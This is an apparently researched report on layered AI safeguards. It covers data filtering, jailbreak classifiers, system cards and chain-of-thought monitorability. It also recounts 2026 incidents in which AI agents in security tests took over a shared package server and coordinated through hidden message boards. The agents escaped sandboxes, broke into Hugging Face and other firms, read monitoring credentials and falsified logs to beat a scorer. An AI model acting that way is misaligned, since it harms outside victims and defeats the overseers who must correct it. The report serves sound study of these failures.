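The first layer was meant to keep models from learning about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues removed related documents from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used another model to list key terms from about 24,000 relevant papers, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in the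 final phase it used a small classifier to check flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

A model can score 46% on the standard four-option test by always picking the longest option, so the test can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

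The researchers also found that filtering made the missing knowledge harder to restore through retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That much training still takes only a modest amount of computing, so the larger obstacle for an attacker may be finding good material, since the research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

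Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies. In an "open-book" test, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit-breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with both layers resisted answering even when given the passage. They also resisted better than models with filtering alone when the researchers gave them worked examples or interfered with their internal activity.

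On its own, circuit-breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, but its effect quickly wore off when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models. Each safeguard therefore covered a condition in which the other failed. None of the models resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

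The open-book gap could be useful to a company that keeps its weights secret. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give vetted researchers access to a separate database. Filtering seems to work much less well on tendencies, such as abusive language, than on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Adding a third layer by training models on deliberately false biology gave no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the knowledge tests. These results come from small models that could not hold a conversation and were tested with questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

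### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic tested a different combination of safeguards against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing allowed and forbidden text, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier checks what users type, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it.

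Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that the model's own refusals had missed. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in the sample, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

People did better than the machine-written attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on every question. The classifiers made attacks much more laborious, but participants still got past them within a week.

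Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a second version that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check based on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% and wrongful refusals at 0.05% of traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, hired attackers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. These results are not directly comparable with the fall from 86% to 4.4%, since the attackers and the measure of success were different. The reduction in extra computing from 24% to about 1% is easier to judge, and it matters because developers are more likely to keep a layer that adds less computing.

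Anthropic designed, built and measured both versions itself. Researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *STACK* (2025) that a layered pipeline that had stopped earlier attacks could still be defeated.

### What such tests can and cannot establish

Running the same attacks with and without a layer measures its marginal value, the harm it stops that the other layers would have let through. This value can vary greatly between attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit-breaking added little to the filtered models on the ordinary knowledge tests but helped on the open-book test. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests might have dropped it to save money. Developers therefore need to test a layer against the threats that the other layers handle badly, as well as against an average sample.

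The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers who attack their own safeguards find only a lower limit on how badly those safeguards can fail, since someone else may find a better attack. Researchers can't draw a random sample of attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas Knight and Leveson could use random inputs as a fair sample of what their programs would meet.

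Even against a fixed threat, testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. If a stack stops all of n independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts, all stopped. American aviation rules allow no more than about one critical failure in a billion flight hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish the independence of separately written programs at that level either. An engineer who multiplies failure rates to reach such a figure is therefore assuming an independence that no feasible test could confirm.

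The experiments also leave out organisational pressures. Researchers ran each layer as its designers intended and counted every block as a success. The tests did not include an engineer who loosens a filter after customers complain, a reviewer with hundreds of alerts to check in an afternoon, or a manager who has already announced the launch date.

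## What developers report about the layers they run

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card that describes how it tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model the company had widely released by September 2026. A Frontier Model Forum report on mitigations describes the practices of the Forum's member companies more generally, but leaves out governance and safety culture.

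### One request, layer by layer

A vaccine researcher and someone trying to build a weapon could use the same words to ask Astra for help with a failed experiment on a dangerous respiratory virus.

The developer can first try to stop the request when it chooses the training data. It can remove documents about dangerous pathogens, as O'Brien and colleagues did for small models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that vaccine work depends on much of the same material, and that a capable model may use harmless sources to work out what the filter removed. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data to reduce personal information, but does not mention a filter for dangerous biology.

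The next layer is the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests or give only a safe answer. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on the most severe biology prompts, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was slightly more likely than Sol to refuse harmless ones. Astra resisted 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while Sol resisted 5.8%. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because those jailbreaks came from attack programs instructed to defeat earlier models.

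Classifiers also check the conversation. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a second check decides whether it is harmful. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help it restricts, so these layers should stop such a request even if the model would have answered it. OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", as engineers recommend for common-cause failure. But the card does not report how often both miss the same request.

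When OpenAI blocks a vaccine researcher's request, the researcher can ask their institution to apply for trusted access. OpenAI checks the organisation and its intended use, then allows some of the restricted help. It continues monitoring and still blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic also separates levels of access, releasing one powerful model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is for general use. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the safeguard on developing advanced language models, a less capable Opus model takes over.

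Someone who wants a weapon will probably rephrase a refused request and try again. If an account's behaviour crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send the account for automated and sometimes human review. It can then switch the account to stricter refusals, remove access to advanced biology or ban the user. This is harder when the user reaches Astra through another company's app. The app's developer can send an identifier for each user, but without one OpenAI may have to act against the whole app.

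Most of these layers would not apply to stolen weights, so OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can reach them, restricts outgoing network traffic and looks for attempts to copy the weights. It describes these controls but gives no figures for how well they would withstand a skilled thief.

People decide whether the whole stack of safeguards is good enough for release. For Astra, OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

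If the request still gets through and someone reports it, a response team tries to fix the weakness, and the fix can become a test for later models. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions.

### When a company adds layers

OpenAI ties its strongest safeguards to two capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

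OpenAI used four tests to check whether Astra had reached High in biology. On one set of virology questions, Astra scored 56%, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as the mark of a strong expert. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Refusal training can therefore hide the capability that determines whether a model needs strong safeguards. Counting refusals as correct avoids underestimating the model, but the true score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%.

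Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High in biology. Astra did not pass the threshold on any of the four newer tests for Critical in biology, but it was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

Anthropic sometimes judges a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Such comparisons save work, but an error in the first assessment can carry over to the second. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

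Anthropic has also found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had clearly crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that one team evaluated that model, another criticised the findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer received the result before the chief executive decided.

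Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. It sets an alert threshold for its tests, and when a model reaches that threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

In each of these accounts, the people who decide work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that three developers' policies all set conditions for halting development, although Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. The law now imposes some outside requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European rules. It covers models in public use and, in some cases, internal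 models that might get around human oversight.

### How a company argues that its layers are enough

When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it wrote that a full one could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally state an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Companies' public arguments are less exact. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 calls the risk "very low but not negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The report covers harm that comes mainly from the model's own actions and excludes cases where people who intend harm play a central role.

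OpenAI expects a novice attempting a biological attack to need repeated help with different problems, so one dangerous answer would probably not be enough. Its safeguards therefore don't have to stop every request, as long as they interrupt the attempt or expose the attacker.

An outside test gives some idea of how much this argument depends on independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Astra gave some kind of answer to the other 17.1%, though such answers can vary widely in how dangerous they are. If an attacker needs five answers and each request has an independent 17.1% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five on the first try is about 1 in 7,000. If one trick works for every question, the chance could be close to 17.1%, whether the attacker needs five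 answers or fifty.

OpenAI accepts that such universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them hard to find. Four private companies looked for them before release, and OpenAI told the companies which stage had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary attackers don't get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is better evidence than a test with a fixed list of prompts, but it covers only what four teams could find in a limited time. If someone finds a universal jailbreak later, OpenAI relies on account monitoring to catch them before they finish. It doesn't report how often or how quickly monitoring does this.

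Developers test layers separately and together, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Separate tests help them locate a weakness, while combined tests can reveal problems in how layers interact, even when each works as intended. Some developers have begun to use these results to estimate residual risk, but the Astra card gives no overall estimate for biology.

### A safety argument for a training run

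*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training. The wider scope matters because an AI agent with access to tools can do damage before its developer releases it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would probably have prevented the attack. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its actions) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. When it announced the pause in August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to check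 the model's behaviour and safeguards first. OpenAI made changes to alignment, containment and monitoring, and each supports a different part of the argument that a run is safe.

Alignment training is meant to make harmful actions rare. OpenAI added tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. One test gave models very difficult hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in other situations.

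Containment is meant to limit the damage if alignment training fails. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training and test environments, and work that did not meet the new rules had to stop. It reported that many Astra workloads were still paused while staff moved them to safer systems. Containment also gets harder as models become more capable. When OpenAI asked Astra to break 22 pieces of software like those in its internal systems, Astra broke 10, while Sol had broken one. Further barriers surround this software, but the result shows how quickly an inner layer can lose its value.

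Monitoring is meant to bring in a person before the model gets through the remaining barriers. Automated systems check all of Astra's tool use and can alert staff. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Stopping by default protects against staff being too busy or hesitant to act. But a fast agent could do a lot in 30 minutes, so the rule depends on containment holding for that long.

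The three parts are not independent. A more capable model may be both better at breaking out of its environment and harder to monitor, in which case the same improvement weakens two layers at once.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. A monitor can search this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol".

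Part of the decline comes from Astra's reasoning often being shorter and leaving out information that a monitor needs. Astra also has more control over its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute also found an increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

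The Institute also found that Astra can do more than Sol without writing out any reasoning. Astra's limit on mathematics problems, measured by how long they take people, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some test questions may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

Monitoring still works in many cases, especially when the monitor can see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. In one test where researchers told Astra to attack a forbidden target, a monitor that could see both caught every successful attack. But actions reveal less about whether a model has deliberately done badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to do this covertly, and the company concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Both tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, and they do not show that it would do the same unprompted.

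OpenAI released Astra despite the weaker monitor, arguing that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety limits. Some evidence supports this. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

However, mentions of being tested also appeared more often in Astra's written reasoning, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1% of its samples at one high setting. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. Both the evidence for good behaviour and the ability to monitor bad behaviour had therefore become less reliable.

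The Institute also found behaviour that did not appear in OpenAI's test with the planted shortcut. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The Institute could not tell whether Astra behaved this way because it had recognised the simulation.

OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It is also studying monitors that read a model's internal activity, but these have to be retrained and readjusted for each model, so a developer can't assume that a monitor tested on one model will work as well on the next.

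### Outside checks and the 2024 expert survey

These company accounts are first-hand and often detailed, and some of the results are unflattering. For example, OpenAI voluntarily reported that one of its main monitors had become less effective. But OpenAI also decides which tests to run, what counts as a pass and what to leave out. It keeps the full report on Astra's safeguards private because some details would help attackers, which is reasonable but means outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

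Outside testers tested only parts of the system. Apollo had three days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute could not finish its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. SecureBio and the four private companies tested the safeguards against misuse. The card reports no outside test of account reviews, of whether someone could steal the weights, or of the final decision to release the model.

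Experts had called for more outside scrutiny two years earlier. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures in four risk areas: critical sectors, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. The table lists the eight measures they identified as priorities and compares each with what OpenAI reports for Astra. The percentages are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four areas, who agreed that a measure would reduce risk.

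| Measure | Experts who agreed | What OpenAI reports for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Partly: a public report on the Hugging Face attack |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Not covered in the system card |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing methods | 63–83% | Partly: experts reviewed threat scenarios |
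| Independent audits before release | 62–87% | Partly: several outside tests, some very short |
| Risk committees and similar governance | 59–79% | Yes |
| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% | No: OpenAI sets its own thresholds |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Yes |

OpenAI has most of the measures it can run by itself. It most clearly lacks a limit set by someone else that it would have to obey. Outside tests inform its decision but are not binding.

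The survey collected earlier opinions about which measures would work, not evidence that they do. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, so as a group they may have given too little weight to practical difficulties. Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. A three-day test that a company arranges for itself could be much less useful than the audits the experts had in mind.

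## What the incidents of 2026 showed about layers failing together

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from four developers broke into the systems of outside organisations while taking security tests. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents got past safeguards at two companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents installed software from a package server, an internal store of programs that they all shared.

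In a technical report in August, OpenAI gave this sequence of events:

- 8–13 May: In training runs, some agents could not reach the files they needed for their tasks. They began leaving notes for one another on the package server.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.
- 26–27 June: Agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
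- 4–7 July: The agents' heavy traffic put the server out of action. Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 10–13 July: Agents found working credentials of Hugging Face users on the public internet and used them to break in. They ran code in 41 places in the company's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.
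- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- 19–21 July: A new alarm led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the main message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

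Many agents were supposed to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. Within hours they had found another way to produce the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built such a check, in which case the agents could have cheated without breaking into Hugging Face.

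### Why each layer failed

| Layer | Why it did not stop the agents |
|---|---|
| Training the model to stay within its task | Earlier training had rewarded some cheating, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of bounds |
| Test design | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to pass |
| Product safeguards, such as classifiers and a second model that reviews risky actions | OpenAI left them out to measure the models' full ability |
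| Separation between agents | All the agents could use the same package server |
| Sandbox | Two agents took control of the virtual machine around it |
| Block on internet access | It stopped direct connections, but the package server could connect on an agent's behalf |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | OpenAI had concentrated on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests |
| Alarm and on-call staff | The alarm sounded on 27 June, but staff let the run continue |
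| Escalation | The leaders in charge of incidents did not realise how significant the message board was |
| Repair of the package server | Staff fixed the flaws they knew about, and agents found others |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Some users' credentials were public, and its systems had flaws that the agents discovered |

Three of these failures had a common cause, the package server, which agents used to contact one another, to reach the internet and to get out again after the repair. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is misleading when failures share a cause in this way. The monitoring was not fully independent either. On 19 July, agents in a later test took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials, but monitoring is less reliable if the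 agents being monitored can get the credentials for it.

People also failed to act on alarms. OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the June alarm came two weeks before it. That alarm would count as a success in a calculation of miss rates. Staff were also slow to respond on 19 July, when they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. The agents did much of that day's damage in between.

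OpenAI expects its newer safeguards to do better. In tests after the incident, it found that adding the instructions and software from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also reports that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But both findings come from studying an attack OpenAI already understood. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few attackers among tens of thousands of agents, and an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the run.

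### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Claude models broke into real systems in six of them. Four of those six runs hit the same organisation, and the other two each hit a different one.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Several layers failed:

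- Network isolation: Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment.
- Checks before testing: Neither company had tested every possible route to the internet.
- Product safeguards: Anthropic had switched them off to measure what the models could do. It believes they would have blocked the attacks.
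- The models' own judgement: Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation.
- Monitoring: Nobody watched the logs in real time. The earliest breaches happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July.
- The victims' defences: The organisations had basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

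Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August the company had added two alignment problems to its explanation, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

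### One contractor behind four companies' breaches

Anthropic's contractor was Irregular, an Israeli startup with roughly 45 employees that also tests models for other developers. In early August, Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved in a case at Meta too. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who attributed the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected.

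In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Irregular then acknowledged that the breaches involving all four developers were part of one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

The incident involving OpenAI and Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* in The Indian Express, Irregular accidentally gave an OpenAI model internet access, and the model broke into a website with the same name as its fictional target.

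Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's database. The engineers had made up the company's name without noticing that a real domain already used it. In a handful of runs, models left the simulated network and attacked the real site.

That explains only the first of Anthropic's three incidents, since the other two came from different scenarios and had different victims. All three depended on internet access that Anthropic thought was off. Irregular's "issue" therefore seems to combine two faults, a name clash in one scenario and an open connection in several. The open connection matters more, because it could have made any scenario dangerous. Irregular also gives no total for the break-ins. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports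 that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one.

There is still good evidence that the shared contractor was a common cause. Irregular has a reason to describe many breaches as one problem, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own explanations were nearly identical, each citing a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Less is public about Meta and Google. The four developers had separate models and safety teams, but they did not have four independent chances to catch a mistake because they all relied on Irregular to isolate the tests. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours per evaluation, and its logs were hard to monitor because a legitimate hacking test looks much like a real attack.

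Because the developers used the same contractor, the repair was also easier to share. After working with a client on the problem, Irregular disabled the scenario and told the affected developers in late July. The public learned more slowly, with Anthropic disclosing its cases on 30 July, three days after it began notifying the victims, and Google confirming its cases seven weeks after that disclosure. Irregular timed its report around its clients' disclosures and does not say when each victim was warned.

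Delayed disclosure is a failure of one layer, because a public warning prompts other companies to check their own systems. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers and testing firms without ties to Irregular had no such warning about the Google case until September, although earlier disclosures had already given them enough reason to check.

A better contractor would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure did not depend on a connection left open by mistake.

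### What worked

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It also replaced some of the stolen credentials, which helped connect the two investigations when OpenAI contacted it about the same credentials. As an outside victim, Hugging Face had an advantage over the developer's own staff because it had no reason to expect an attack. OpenAI's responders knew that a hacking test was running, which may have made the June activity look less alarming to them.

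Outside detection was uneven in Anthropic's cases. Two of the victims noticed nothing. In Mythos 5's case, a public software registry automatically removed the malicious package the model had uploaded, but only after about an hour, when 15 real systems had already run it.

Anthropic's newest model, an internal research version, stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real. By then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that differed in many ways.

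Human responders were effective once they decided to act. OpenAI's staff took the compromised server offline on 5 July. On 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, closed 311 places where agents had exchanged messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its review.

Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and two days later the company halted training of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another version still in use. A company can miss a model when it orders a shutdown if it has no complete list of where the model's copies are running.

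### Gaps in the incident reports

None of these reports counts the failures that safeguards caught. Anthropic reports known break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, but not how many attempts a sandbox or network block prevented. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but doesn't give the underlying totals. Nobody can use these figures to calculate a layer's miss rate or how often two layers fail together.

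The tests also had some safeguards switched off, so the break-ins are better evidence about containment during development, when developers intentionally do without some other protections. They don't show how often the full set of layers around a public product would fail.

The companies that wrote the reports have an interest in how the incidents look. Anthropic ended its account by listing ways its cases differed from OpenAI's. The joint METR and Redwood investigation offers an outside check, but OpenAI chose the period it covered, could remove confidential material and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from its scope. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues openly considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI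 removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves. They relied for much of the analysis on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made mistakes, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. If Sol tends to excuse the kind of behaviour it took part in, the investigation's findings may share that bias.

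The two main accounts also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify an agent's actions affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests. The two groups may be referring to different records. The discrepancy matters because the new monitors rely on accurate records of what agents do.

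METR has called for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months.

### Pauses and reassigned staff

Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research systems and extend monitoring. The new 30-minute limit on unresolved alarms addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. In its August report, OpenAI left the decision to pause with staff and was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds. A week later, Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. Whether it is automatic matters because the June responders had investigated the alarm and let the run continue.

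Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained closed until staff reviewed them or updated the monitoring, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its sandboxes and introduce real-time monitoring. The new monitor blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

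Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Pretraining researchers took on security and safeguard tasks, and product teams stopped developing new features. These changes began in early April, around the time the company said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, as Gizmodo reports. They were not a response to the breaches, although Anthropic described both in the same August post. The first breach also happened in April but went unnoticed until July. Anthropic had put many more people to work on its defences, but the open connection was in a contractor's test environment, where neither company had checked for it.

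## Safety culture: case studies, staff accounts and ratings

In June 2026 an alarm at OpenAI worked as designed, but the staff on call let the test continue. How people respond to an alarm depends partly on their organization's safety culture. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have studied their safety culture for decades, while AI companies have published very little about theirs.

### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

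The IAEA's advisory group brought the term "safety culture" into wide use in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The report mainly blamed the plant's operators, who had broken rules during a test. In 1992 the group revised its account. It gave more weight to the reactor's design and found a weak safety culture among designers and regulators too. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. The designers told other plants, but nobody fixed the fault or made sure operators understood it. Three years later the same effect probably helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor.

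Researchers who assess safety culture look at how an organisation treats near misses like the one at Ignalina, and whether staff can report mistakes without punishment. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Researchers also look at whether junior people can stop work. Any crew member on the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier can halt a landing if they see a danger.

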